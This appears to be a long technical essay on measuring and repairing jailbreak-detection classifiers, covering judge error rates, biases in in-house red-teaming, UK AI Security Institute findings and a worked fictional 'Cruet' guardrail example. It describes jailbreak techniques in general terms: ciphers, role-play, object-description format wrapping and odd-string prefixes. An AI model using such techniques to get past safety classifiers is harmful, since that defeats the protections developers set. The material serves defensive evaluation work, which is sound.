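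In biology, the judge missed 20 of 60 successes, or 33% (confidence interval 23% to 46%). An attack that succeeded on every biology request would therefore have an average measured success rate of 67%, below the 75% threshold. On the 72 requests in the final stage, it would reach 75% by chance about 8% of the time.

Yet the expert pool contained ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. If a perfect attack had only an 8% chance of being judged universal, a pool of 500 would have needed about 120 perfect attacks to produce ten. Much more likely, the judge missed far fewer than a third of the successes from those ten attacks. Its error rate must therefore depend on the attack or on the kind of answer the attack produces, so no single correction will suit every attack.

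FAR.AI's sampling is another reason for caution. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced all the real successes, Timm and colleagues picked roughly equal numbers of answers that the judge had labeled successes and failures. The miss rate depends on that split. If the judge had labeled most answers failures, and the same share of those labels were wrong, the miss rate would be higher.

The labels can also answer a different question, which is how often each verdict was right. Of the 194 answers from these two models that the judge called successes, 188 were. Of the 206 that it called failures, 58 were really successes. If these proportions held for an attack that scored 75%, its true rate would be

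0.75 × (188 / 194) + 0.25 × (58 / 206) ≈ 80%,

not 98%. Both calculations find that the scores are too low, but they disagree about how much. Only labels for the particular attack could settle it.

Errors by the judge can't explain why hundreds of universal jailbreaks were found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the judge's miss rate on Claude and GPT models is unknown. After the second review, none of the sample's 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 counted as a success, so there were no successes from which to measure it.

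### A judge with the opposite fault

The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, an ensemble of language models, mostly errs by calling safe answers unsafe. It misjudged 37.9% of safe answers this way and called 16.4% of unsafe answers safe. MLCommons tuned it to miss few harmful answers, which tends to produce more false alarms, whereas FAR.AI's three requirements tend to produce fewer false alarms but miss more harmful answers.

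The difference between the two judges matters a lot when harmful answers are rare. On the same 1,000 answers, 200 of them harmful, FAR.AI's judge would count about 171 successes and MLCommons' judge about 470 if their published error rates applied.

The two also define harm differently. MLCommons gives each answer one score from 0 to 2 for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable, and another for how much it helps someone carry out the act. For most subjects, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe, so an answer that strongly approves of mustard gas without explaining how to make it would count as unsafe. A developer whose classifier is meant only to block instructions should use the second scale alone.

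It is tempting to correct the benchmark's results with the formula above, but the correction fails. The benchmark reported that 18.65% of answers under attack were unsafe. If the judge really flagged 37.9% of safe answers, a panel of perfectly safe models would have scored twice that. Solving for the true rate gives

(0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) ≈ −42%,

which is impossible. The judge must have raised far fewer false alarms in the benchmark than on the labelled answers used to test it. Those came from 15 prompts, ten attacks and 12 models, and probably included a larger share of confusing cases.

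MLCommons chose its judge by comparing candidate ensembles on 859 human-labelled answers and picking the one with the best balance of errors, but this didn't remove the judge's bias. It then left the published rates uncorrected, warned readers not to treat them as precise, and graded each model relative to a reference model. Relative grading cancels an error only if the judge makes it equally often on every model. If the judge tends to wrongly flag answers in code, for example, a model that replies in code more often than the reference model will get a worse grade than it deserves.

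The labels have weaknesses too. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88), but much less on the two scales it was based on (0.54 and 0.63). One person labelled the other 819. For its next version, MLCommons plans to redesign the judge and build a larger set of labelled answers in which reviewers resolve disagreements.

### Whether attacks make the answers worse

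An answer can be wrong even when a judge correctly rates it as detailed. This is most likely when the attack makes the model work through a cipher or riddle, because the model has to handle the disguise as well as the question. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss of quality in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Bomb instructions are hard to grade, so they trained models to refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics, used jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and graded the answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

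Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions with four options each, so guessing alone scores 25%. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack, which left about half of its advantage over guessing, and to 32.3% under another, which left only 15% of it. A novice who relied on the model under the second attack would get mostly wrong answers.

Jailbreaks reduce performance much less in stronger models, which weakens the case for discounting successful attacks on them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on Claude models using five sets of harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its thinking set to the maximum, lost 7.7%.

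Much of the difference comes from ciphers, since the larger models can read some that Haiku can't. Role-play and similar tricks reduced performance very little for every model above Haiku. Performance fell more on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on questions of recall. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the set that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that needed the least.

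The most worrying result is that the UK AI Security Institute's boundary-point search got past Anthropic's deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful prompts, depending on the model, and lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. The search finds a string to put in front of the question without changing the question, which may be why the model can ignore the string and answer normally. Strings that worked better against the classifier did not make the answers any worse.

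Some of these losses may be larger than they look. All five sets are multiple choice, so part of every score comes from guessing, which no attack can prevent. A model that falls from 75% to 50% on a four-option test has lost a third of its score but half of its advantage over guessing. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best, to imitate a determined attacker. A less careful attacker would do worse. In a preliminary test on a longer task, where the model worked as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average.

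Even so, Zhu and colleagues are right to advise against relying on bad answers as a safeguard. The loss in answer quality depends on the model, the attack and the task, so a developer who wants to count it as protection should measure it for that specific combination.

Timm and colleagues cite this study to explain why their leaderboard doesn't check whether answers are correct. The study covers only Claude models, though, and all of the leaderboard's universal jailbreaks were for Grok and Gemini. The same pattern may well hold for those models, but nobody has shown that it does.

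### Validating a judge

At least two people should label each answer before anyone runs the judge. FAR.AI's annotators began with ten shared examples and refined their instructions after comparing results. If two people who have read the same rules disagree about one answer in five, the rules need rewriting. We also can't expect a judge to match the labels more closely than the people match each other.

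The sample should cover every attack mechanism and every model in the test, because errors vary with both. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which presents a jailbreak defence, used 50 answers from each type of attack, labelled by majority vote of three experts. Fifty answers are enough to identify a judge that fails badly on ciphers but not to confirm that a judge is accurate, since one that makes no errors in 50 could still have an error rate of nearly 6%. Estimating a miss rate near 20% to within five percentage points takes about 250 real successes. A well-guarded system may not produce that many, but the developer can get more by running the same attacks with the classifier switched off.

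If one verdict makes up a larger share of the sample than of the full test, the results need weighting. Suppose a judge has graded 10,000 answers from the mustard assistant and called 200 of them successes. The developer labels all 200 and finds that 190 are real, then labels 500 of the other 9,800 and finds five more. Five in 500 implies about 98 in 9,800, so the judge missed roughly 98 of 288 successes, or 34%. Without weighting, the miss rate would appear to be five in 195, or 2.6%. The 34% is still a rough estimate, because it rests on only five cases, and the number of missed successes could be anywhere from about 30 to 230.

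The judge's error rate then has to be small compared with the effect it is used to measure. *LITMUS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, is a good example. Two people labelled each of 351 cases, and the benchmark's creators settled disagreements. The relevant part of the judge was wrong in about 2% of cases, while the reported effect occurred in 8% to 10%. *LITMUS* also checked that the judge did no worse on stronger models. If a new mustard classifier cuts the attack success rate from 4% to 3%, a judge that counts 2% of failed attacks as successes can't show that the classifier is better unless people confirm the successes by hand.

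A developer who uses labels to choose between judges needs fresh labels to measure how well the chosen judge performs. *DoubtProbe* compared at least seven models and chose GPT-4o, which agreed with the experts 98.3% of the time. The highest of several scores is partly luck, so 98.3% is probably a little high. The developer also has to repeat the validation whenever the judge, the attacks or the guarded model changes.

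The hardest errors to find are those that the judge shares with the rest of the test. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned their classifiers from Claude models on examples written to a set of rules, and also gave rules about harmful and harmless topics to the model that wrote the rubrics. If such rules omitted mustard powder, the classifier might never learn to block it, and the rubric might award no points for it. An attack that obtained a perfect recipe for mustard powder would then count as a failure. The risk is greater if the same family of models also writes the attacks, because those models may never ask for mustard powder.

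FAR.AI used a DeepSeek model to write most of the requests and rubrics, and an OpenAI model to grade the answers. But the OpenAI judge also graded OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the labelled sample had no real successes from a GPT model, so it couldn't show whether the judge was lenient toward GPT models. MLCommons didn't test any of the models it used in its judge, but found after running the benchmark that one of the tested models had helped write an attack. A second judge from another developer will catch some shared errors but not a gap in the rubric, so people who know the subject should write some of the rubrics without seeing the classifier's rules.

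## What testing your own classifier cannot show

Either the judge or the people who run the test can share a blind spot with the classifier. A developer that red-teams its own classifier chooses the attackers, the budget, the definition of success and the results to publish. These choices can make the classifier look stronger than it is, even if everyone involved is honest.

### What Anthropic's bounty missed

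Anthropic's two-stage cascade of exchange classifiers is the clearest case. Participants in its bounty programme made about 569,000 attempts and found no attack that got all eight weapons questions answered in enough detail. If those attempts had been a random sample of all possible attacks, the rule of three would imply that fewer than about one in 190,000 attacks work on all eight questions.

Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bound of one in 190,000, like any such bound, covered only the kind of attempts in the sample.

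The footnote omits how many experts there were, how long they worked and what they could see. The paper credits the British and American government institutes and FAR.AI with red-teaming various versions of the system, so the experts may have come from one of them. Anyone who could see the classifiers' scores would have had a large advantage over a bounty participant. The finding shows that universal jailbreaks existed and that more than half a million attempts had missed them, but not that the participants were unskilled.

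There is no such footnote about Anthropic's final system, which uses a probe as its first stage. The experts may have attacked it and failed, or they may not have tried. We can't tell which from the bounty's 1,736 hours, because a similar bounty had already missed universal jailbreaks in the cascade.

### Testers who think like the designers

People who build a classifier tend to attack the weaknesses they have thought of, which are the ones they have already tried to fix. This is probably one reason most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked nearly perfect in their designers' own tests.

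The designers' assumptions can also enter a test through its data. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of the cascade's first stage so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal red-teaming data. This is sensible, but testing on the same data would make the first stage look almost perfect, however badly it handled unfamiliar attacks. In a separate experiment, they combined the scores of two classifiers and chose the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set. This makes the result look slightly too good, though the effect is probably small for the combination of a probe and a small classifier, where equal weights did almost as well.

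A reader should suspect this bias when every attack in a report comes from the team that built the classifier, or from data the team used to train or tune it. Outside testers can also pick up the designers' outlook. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report that accompanies the model) describes four private red-teaming organisations and says that working with the same testers over many launches lets them learn the company's categories of harm. This can help them start work faster, but they may also stop looking in places the company doesn't consider important.

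Two testers who work separately can estimate how much both of them missed. Suppose the builders of a mustard classifier find ten weaknesses. A colleague from another team finds six, and three of those are already on the builders' list. The builders therefore found about half of what the colleague found, which suggests that their ten are about half of all the weaknesses. The general formula is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m,

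where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each side found and m is the number that both found. Here N is 20. The two sides have found 13 different weaknesses between them, so about seven remain.

Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. It assumes that fish caught the first time are no more likely than others to be caught again. If the colleague thinks like the builders, or if some weaknesses are so obvious that everybody finds them, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate of seven is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and it is rough because the numbers are so small.

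### Testing that ends on the launch date

A search for jailbreaks has no clear end point, so it usually stops when the money runs out or the product has to ship. The GPT-5.6 system card, which is unusually open about this, reports that UK AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds and that OpenAI improved them after each one. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours. OpenAI released the model in July 2026 after working to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

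The same card reports that OpenAI dealt with everything the four private organisations found before launch. A developer can fix every known weakness without learning how many unknown ones remain, so these fixes do not show that the testers had run out of attacks.

The number of new weaknesses found in each week or round is more useful. If the testers of a mustard classifier find six in the first week, five in the second and five in the third, they will probably find about five more in a fourth, even if the engineers have fixed all sixteen. Counts of six, two and none could mean that fewer weaknesses remain, although the testers may have run out of ideas.

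A report should also state which version each group tested. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't check the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI also reports that the final setup blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its other red-teaming campaigns. That is good evidence about those jailbreaks, but UK AISI independently tested only an earlier version.

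### Choosing the criterion and the results

Developers can define success in a way that makes a bad result look good, often without meaning to. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. By that definition, the one attack that got at least six of the eight answers from their final system may well have been universal. The paper reports this attack, but its abstract mentions only that no attack got all eight answers, which is a stricter standard for a universal jailbreak.

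The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of threshold. OpenAI tested its best automated jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With the jailbreak, Sol completed 10.0% of the tasks at first, and 0% after OpenAI added more safeguards. When it later announced GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, while Astra refused 91.5%.

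These figures are compatible. The 0% measures one attack against all the safeguards together, while the 59% appears to measure how often the model itself refuses under a range of attacks. But a reader who saw only the 0% would judge Sol's resistance to jailbreaks very differently from one who saw only the 59%.

Some claims come with no measure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, based on offline tests and internal and external red-teaming. It doesn't give the hours of testing, the number of testers or the success criterion, and refers readers to the full system card. Many people will read and quote only the summary, which has to leave things out.

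Developers also choose which results to publish, and they have a good reason to withhold some. The GPT-5.6 card, for example, summarises an internal report that contains details attackers could use. But outsiders can't tell whether a result was left out because it would help attackers or because it would embarrass the developer.

Selective publication can make a weak classifier look strong. Suppose a classifier is weak enough that a typical red-team exercise has only a 30% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. If the developer runs three independent exercises, the chance that at least one finds nothing is

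1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

A developer who publishes only the best of the three will therefore usually report a clean result. To guard against this, a report has to state how many exercises took place, including any the developer abandoned.

### When the searchers are weak

A failed search can mean that the classifier is strong or that the searchers weren't good enough. How much it should reassure anyone depends on the chance that these particular testers would have found a universal jailbreak if one existed. If that chance is d, and the probability of a universal jailbreak before the test was P, the probability after a failed search is

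P × (1 − d) / [P × (1 − d) + (1 − P)].

Suppose P, the probability before testing that a universal jailbreak exists, is 90%. This is reasonable because experts have found universal jailbreaks in many leading systems. If the testers had a 30% chance of finding one that existed, their failure lowers the probability only to 86%, so it is almost worthless as evidence. If they had a 95% chance, their failure lowers it to 31%, which makes it quite strong evidence.

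Developers rarely estimate d, but they can by planting a weakness. For example, an engineer who won't take part in the exercise could prepare a test copy of the mustard classifier that doesn't flag requests in Welsh. If none of the testers notices within 40 hours, their failure to find other weaknesses is little evidence that none exist. The planted weakness needs to be about as hard to find as a real one. An older version of the classifier with a known universal jailbreak may therefore be better, if the testers haven't seen the jailbreak.

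A report that calls its testers "experts" but mentions nothing they have ever broken gives readers no way to judge d.

### The UK AI Security Institute's record

The best evidence that P should be high comes from UK AISI, whose red team has tested most of the leading companies' safeguards. In December 2025, one of its members, Davies, reported that the team had jailbroken every model it had tried. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, adds that the jailbreaks were universal and produced answers nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's. In February 2026, UK AISI still reported success against every model it had tested.

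The time needed varied enormously:

| Reported | System | Kind of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A leading system | Biological | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | A leading system released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| December 2025 | One model, tested on two kinds of request | Biological | About 5 hours |
| | | Other | About 10 minutes |
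| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours, in every round |

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is real progress, but the comparison covers only two systems. UK AISI doesn't name them, and they may come from different companies. The ten-minute attack was already public and the seven-hour one was new, so part of the difference depends on whether someone had already published a working attack. Davies calls time a rough measure.

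Protection also varies by subject and by company. Davies attributes the difference between five hours and ten minutes on the same model to companies' dedicated work on a narrow set of biological requests. A developer that has tested its classifier thoroughly on biology therefore can't assume it works as well on other subjects. Davies also says that, for similar requests, some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

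A developer also cannot expect the next model to be safer just because it is more capable. The institute used data from a public contest and found that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* listed no second trends report by late November 2026, so the figures for this year come from OpenAI's system cards and are hard to compare with the earlier ones. GPT-5.5's six hours were for cyber misuse, not biology. For GPT-5.6, the institute could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, the exact wording of its policies and the classifiers' labels in real time. An ordinary attacker without that access would probably need much longer. Davies says the institute's attacks have become more sophisticated as defences have improved, so six hours in 2026 may represent a stronger defence than six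 hours would have in 2024.

The institute also doesn't say how many systems it tried to jailbreak when it claims to have broken every one. It has studied more than 30 systems since 2023, but that total includes work on other subjects, such as what models can do in biology.

A developer whose own testers find no universal jailbreak should still assume that skilled people with good access could probably find one. This doesn't mean that every classifier is equally weak, or that a novice could repeat what the institute did.

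### Why inside testing is still necessary

A developer can run tests that outsiders can't, because it has the classifier's weights, exact scores and real traffic, and can switch off one safeguard at a time.

Switching off the safeguards shows how dangerous a jailbreak would be if it got through. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under OpenAI's best automated jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. The attack barely reduced the model's abilities, so OpenAI couldn't rely on worse answers to limit the harm. An outsider who saw only the 10.0% success rate would not have known whether the classifiers were stopping the attack or the jailbreak was making the model worse at the tasks.

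Developers can also run far more automated tests than most outsiders. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of running one A100, a processor used for AI, for 700,000 hours, or about 80 years.

The most important advantage of testing your own classifier is that you can find and repair a weakness before any real attacker can use it, as OpenAI did with its best automated jailbreak. An outside test after release can only find weaknesses that are already exposed.

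But even a huge internal effort can't replace a different group of attackers. Despite those 700,000 hours, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing. OpenAI was still improving the safeguards during those rounds, so the results aren't a clean comparison of human and automated testing. They do suggest that the institute was trying attacks that the automated search had missed.

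### What outside testers depend on

The institute's success also depended on OpenAI's help. In an earlier project on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors. OpenAI also turned off some protections so that the institute could test the others separately. A company could give testers only an ordinary account and still truthfully call the test independent, but the testers would probably find much less.

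An outside test may not cover jailbreaks, so readers need to know what the outsiders tested as well as who they were. SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, assessed GPT-5.5 before its release, and the model's system card describes the results under external evaluations. But SecureBio mainly measured the model's biology knowledge and abilities, with the biological filters switched off, and didn't systematically test how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

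Outsiders who work without the company's help avoid this dependence, but they usually have less access and must rely on simpler attacks. In testing for its leaderboard, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, although UK AISI had found them in every round before launch. One likely reason is that OpenAI had by then fixed the jailbreaks UK AISI reported. Another is that FAR.AI used a fixed set of attacks that didn't adapt to the model's replies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also reports that FAR.AI held some attacks back.

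Money and goodwill can also influence outside testers. A red-teaming company that wants to be hired for the next launch has a reason not to embarrass its client, and a government institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. There is no sign that these incentives softened UK AISI's findings on GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6, which were unflattering. But the public learned of both sets of findings from documents that OpenAI wrote, and the institute's own trends report does not name the systems the institute broke. Testers who have no agreement with the company may also need legal protection.

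Inside and outside tests are therefore most useful together, because outsiders contribute ideas that the developer's staff didn't have, and the developer gives them access and makes the repairs.

### What a small team can do

A five-person team that puts a guardrail classifier around a cooking assistant probably can't get a government institute to attack it. The same people often build the classifier, test it and decide when to launch, but they can still remove some of the bias that comes from testing their own work.

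Before the first attack, the team should send a dated copy of its test plan, including the success criterion and the rules for reporting, to someone outside the team. If the team later changes the criterion, it should report the result under both versions. It should also report how well the best attack did, even if that attack fell short. For example, if an attack has to get six of eight banned recipes to count as a success and the best one gets five, the team should report that result, not only that no attack succeeded.

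Someone who didn't build the classifier should attack it. A colleague from another project is better than nothing, and a friend who enjoys breaking things may be better still. The attacker should start without the design documents or the team's list of known weaknesses, so that the first attempts are independent. The team can then use the overlap between its list and the attacker's to estimate how many weaknesses both missed. After that, the team can share the documents to help the attacker find more.

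If a language model writes some of the attacks, it should come from a different family than the classifier, so that the two are less likely to share blind spots. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two separate language-model classifiers agreed more closely with each other than one of them did with a probe, even though all three had learned from similar data. That result concerns classifiers, not attack generators, but trying a second family takes very little work.

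The team should also keep some attacks out of training. For one set of tests, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never gone into training. Splitting attacks between training and testing by person is better than splitting them at random, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. But two people can use the same trick, so a small team should also hold out all attacks that use certain mechanisms.

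Suppose the team knows five attack mechanisms. It trains the classifier on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each mechanism has been left out once. If the classifier catches 97% of new attacks that use the mechanisms it was trained on, but only 70% of those that use the one left out, the 70% is a better guide to how it will handle a mechanism nobody on the team has thought of. For the final version, the team can train on four and save the fifth for the published test. Once the engineers use the result to improve the classifier, that mechanism is no longer held out, and they need a new one.

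A team that uses a downloaded classifier may not know what the classifier was trained on. In that case, the team can come closest to testing it on unseen attacks by using attacks based on ideas that appeared after its release.

A team that tests its own classifier should publish how many people took part, how experienced they were, how many hours and queries they used, what access they had, and which version they attacked. It should also list what it did not test. These details may make the test look small, but they let readers judge whether a more determined attacker would have done better.

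"Cruet is robust to jailbreaks" claims far more than two colleagues can establish in a couple of weeks. Their test could support this sentence:

> In November 2026, two colleagues who had not worked on Cruet 2.3 each spent 40 hours attacking it through the phone app, using seven attack mechanisms. They found no single attack that got usable recipes for six or more of the eight banned condiments; the best got four. One of the two found a weakness that we had planted. We did not test Cruet 2.3 against expert attackers or large automated searches, and we did not test the business interface.

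## Repairing, retesting and reporting

The best attack on Cruet got recipes for four of the eight banned condiments. That isn't enough to disprove the claim in the test plan, but real users could exploit the same weakness, so the team has to repair it. The quickest repair is to block the exact prompt. This stops people who copy it, but anyone who understands why the prompt worked can write another one that works.

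### Finding what made the attack work

Suppose the attack asks in Welsh for the recipe written as a label for a museum of Victorian kitchens, and the user claims to be the curator. The team removes one element at a time and tries each version on all eight condiments. If the attack works just as well in English and without the curator claim, but fails without the museum label, the label format is what makes it work. The team should then try similar formats, such as an auction catalogue or a brass plaque. If these work too, Cruet's underlying weakness is that it misses recipes written as descriptions of objects.

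In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on MTK, a detector that uses a model's internal activations. They put 850 harmful requests into a template and added a string of odd text from a published attack to each one. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts, MTK caught 0.7% of these attacks on Llama-3 and 96.9% when the strings were removed, so the strings caused nearly all the misses. On Vicuna, removing the strings raised the catch rate only from 1.8% to 6.7%, so repairing that detector by blocking odd strings would have left its main weakness in place.

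### Choosing between a threshold, new data and a new design

The logs show which layer should have stopped the attack and what score it gave. If the score was just below the threshold, a lower threshold may be enough. In one of Tehabsim and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of the attacks with odd strings when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% of those attacks when it flagged 7.6%. But few companies could accept either rate of false alarms, and MTK caught none of the attacks when false alarms were limited to about 1%.

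If the score was far too low, but the classifier received all the text it needed, the team should try new training data. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested a way to do this with only a few observed jailbreaks. A language model writes up to 1,000 variants for each jailbreak strategy, and developers fine-tune the guard model on them. Fine-tuning with these variants was the best defence tested, but without them it did worse than a defence that adds instructions to the prompt. The experimenters repeated examples when they had fewer variants, so the training set was the same size in every run. The improvement therefore came from more varied examples, which suggests that the guard had learned something more general than the original wording.

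If the classifier never received the text it needed, neither change will help, and the team needs a new design, as when Anthropic adopted the exchange classifier.

A repair in June 2026 shows how hard it is to judge the result from outside. Amazon researchers had got Claude Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. It trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report and restored access on 1 July. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and American government testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. But Anthropic's announcement has no catch rate for related techniques, so readers can't tell how much of the underlying weakness the repair fixed. It also has no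 figure for the extra false alarms on coding requests.

### Checking that the repair did no damage

A repair for one attack mechanism can make a classifier worse at catching attacks that use others. MTK compares each prompt with 1,600 reference examples, half of them harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful examples with ones that resembled the odd-string attack. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful examples. Each time, they reset the threshold so that MTK flagged about 5% of harmless prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that MTK caught.

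| Guarded model | Odd strings, control | Odd strings, repaired | Other attacks, control | Other attacks, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

The repair worked on three of the models, though two of them lost six or seven points on other attacks. On Mistral, it failed against the attack it was meant for and ruined detection of the others. A developer who retested only the odd strings on Llama-3 or Vicuna would have reported a perfect repair.

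Some of the loss may have occurred because the new examples replaced old ones, leaving MTK with fewer ordinary harmful examples. Adding examples without removing any might do less damage. MTK also works differently from a fine-tuned guardrail classifier, so the effect may be larger or smaller in one. Rerunning every known attack mechanism after each repair is still worthwhile, because the attacks already exist.

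### Retesting with attacks from other people

The retest also needs attacks that the engineers didn't use for the repair. Suppose one tester submitted 50 versions of the museum attack, and the team sets aside a random fifth of all its prompts for testing. About 40 versions end up in the training data and ten in the test. The repaired classifier will probably catch those ten, because it has trained on near copies of them.

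Splitting the data by tester avoids this. Cunningham and colleagues set aside about 7,000 exchanges this way, and about 1.4% of the attacks in them got past the best probe. That figure may be slightly too low, because they counted an attack as stopped even if the probe flagged it only after some of the answer had appeared.

The retest should also include an attack mechanism left out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector of attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions by leaving each of four attack families out of both training and validation in turn. Excluding the family from validation is important because developers use validation data to choose between versions of a classifier. The detector caught 99.98% of the unfamiliar attacks on average and raised no false alarms.

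That result looks almost too good. All four families try to extract the same thing, so they may be far more alike than a museum label and a cipher are. Each test also used only about 1,000 harmless prompts, so by the rule of three the true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.3%.

For Cruet, the team could train on museum labels and auction catalogues and save the brass plaques for the retest. Somebody who had no part in the repair should write the plaques. The colleague who found the original attack should also get another try, since they are best placed to find a way around the repair.

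### Putting harmless requests into attack formats

Cruet could pass all these tests for the wrong reason. If every museum label in its training data contained a banned recipe, it may have learned to block museum labels. The team can check this by putting harmless requests into the same format. Suppose the team retrains Cruet on the museum attack to produce Cruet 2.4, then runs 400 requests, half for banned condiments and half for soup. The table shows how many requests Cruet flags.

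| | Banned condiment | Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Museum label | 95 of 100 | 88 of 100 |

Cruet is mostly reacting to the museum label, since it also blocks 88% of the soups on museum labels. The repair is therefore less successful than it looks from the left-hand column.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found almost the same fault in a real detector, which flagged 78% of harmless prompts in a jailbreak template. After retraining on harmless prompts in the template, labelled as harmless, the detector flagged none of them. Both versions caught every harmful prompt in the template, so a test with only harmful prompts would have shown no difference between them. The same fix failed at one of two places in another type of model, so developers can't assume it will always work.

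The harmless requests have to match the harmful ones closely. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic and answer format and the same position in the same wrapper. Even so, one counterpart was harmful and another was garbled, so a second person should read every pair before the test. Soup is a rather easy counterpart for mustard, and a label about the history of mustard pots would be a stricter test.

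Developers can also use WildJailbreak, a public dataset whose test portion has 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, all written in the style of jailbreaks. *CT0* (2026) reports that a language-model judge caught 96.6% of the harmful requests but also flagged 30 of the harmless ones (14.3%). With so few harmless requests, the true rate of wrongly flagged requests could be from about 10% to 20%.

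Blocking a format can be reasonable if hardly anyone but attackers uses it. Tehabsim and colleagues tried a simple filter that flags improbable text. With false alarms limited to about 1%, it caught every odd-string attack on three of the four models. But across all twelve families of attack, it caught only 9% to 17% on average, because most jailbreaks are written in ordinary language. Such a filter is a useful extra layer, but the developer should report its results separately from those of a classifier meant to recognise harm.

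### Deciding when to release the repaired classifier

The team needs to set a release rule before it sees the new results, or it will be tempted to excuse bad ones. In a 2026 talk for SecWest, a group of security conferences, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju described a guardrail that automated agents attack continuously. His team verifies the attacks that the guardrail missed and retrains it on them, along with legitimate prompts that it wrongly blocked. A new version ships only if its catch rate does not drop and its false positives stay within a set limit.

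For Cruet, the rule might be that the new version must:

- catch at least 90% of the attacks that use the repaired mechanism and were kept out of training;
- lose no more than three percentage points on any other mechanism;
- stay within both of the test plan's limits on false alarms;
- flag at most ten of 100 harmless requests in each attack format.

Cruet 2.4 fails the last condition. Suppose the team adds harmless museum labels to the training data, and the next version, Cruet 2.5, flags 93 of the 100 banned condiments on labels and four of the 100 soups. It can ship if it also meets the other conditions.

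A three-point allowance is only useful if the team tests with enough attacks. Suppose the old and new versions each catch 90% of attacks in the long run, and the team tests each version on its own set of fresh attacks for each of ten mechanisms. With 100 attacks per mechanism, the new version has only about a 10% chance of scoring no more than three points below the old one on all ten. With 1,000 per mechanism, the chance is about 89%. Running both versions on the same attacks reduces the number needed.

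The allowance also needs to be paired with a fixed minimum score. If each release may lose three points, five releases can lose 15 in total even though each one passes.

Retraining shifts the scores, so the engineers have to reset the threshold before they apply the rule. They should use real traffic to do this. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of a tidy collection of written instructions, MTK flagged 12% to 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model.

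A developer may have a good reason to exceed the false-alarm budget. Anthropic accepted more false alarms on coding requests to get Fable 5 back online, and a company facing a dangerous attack might do the same. A developer that exceeds the budget should publish the new rate and a date for bringing it down.

### What to publish about a repair

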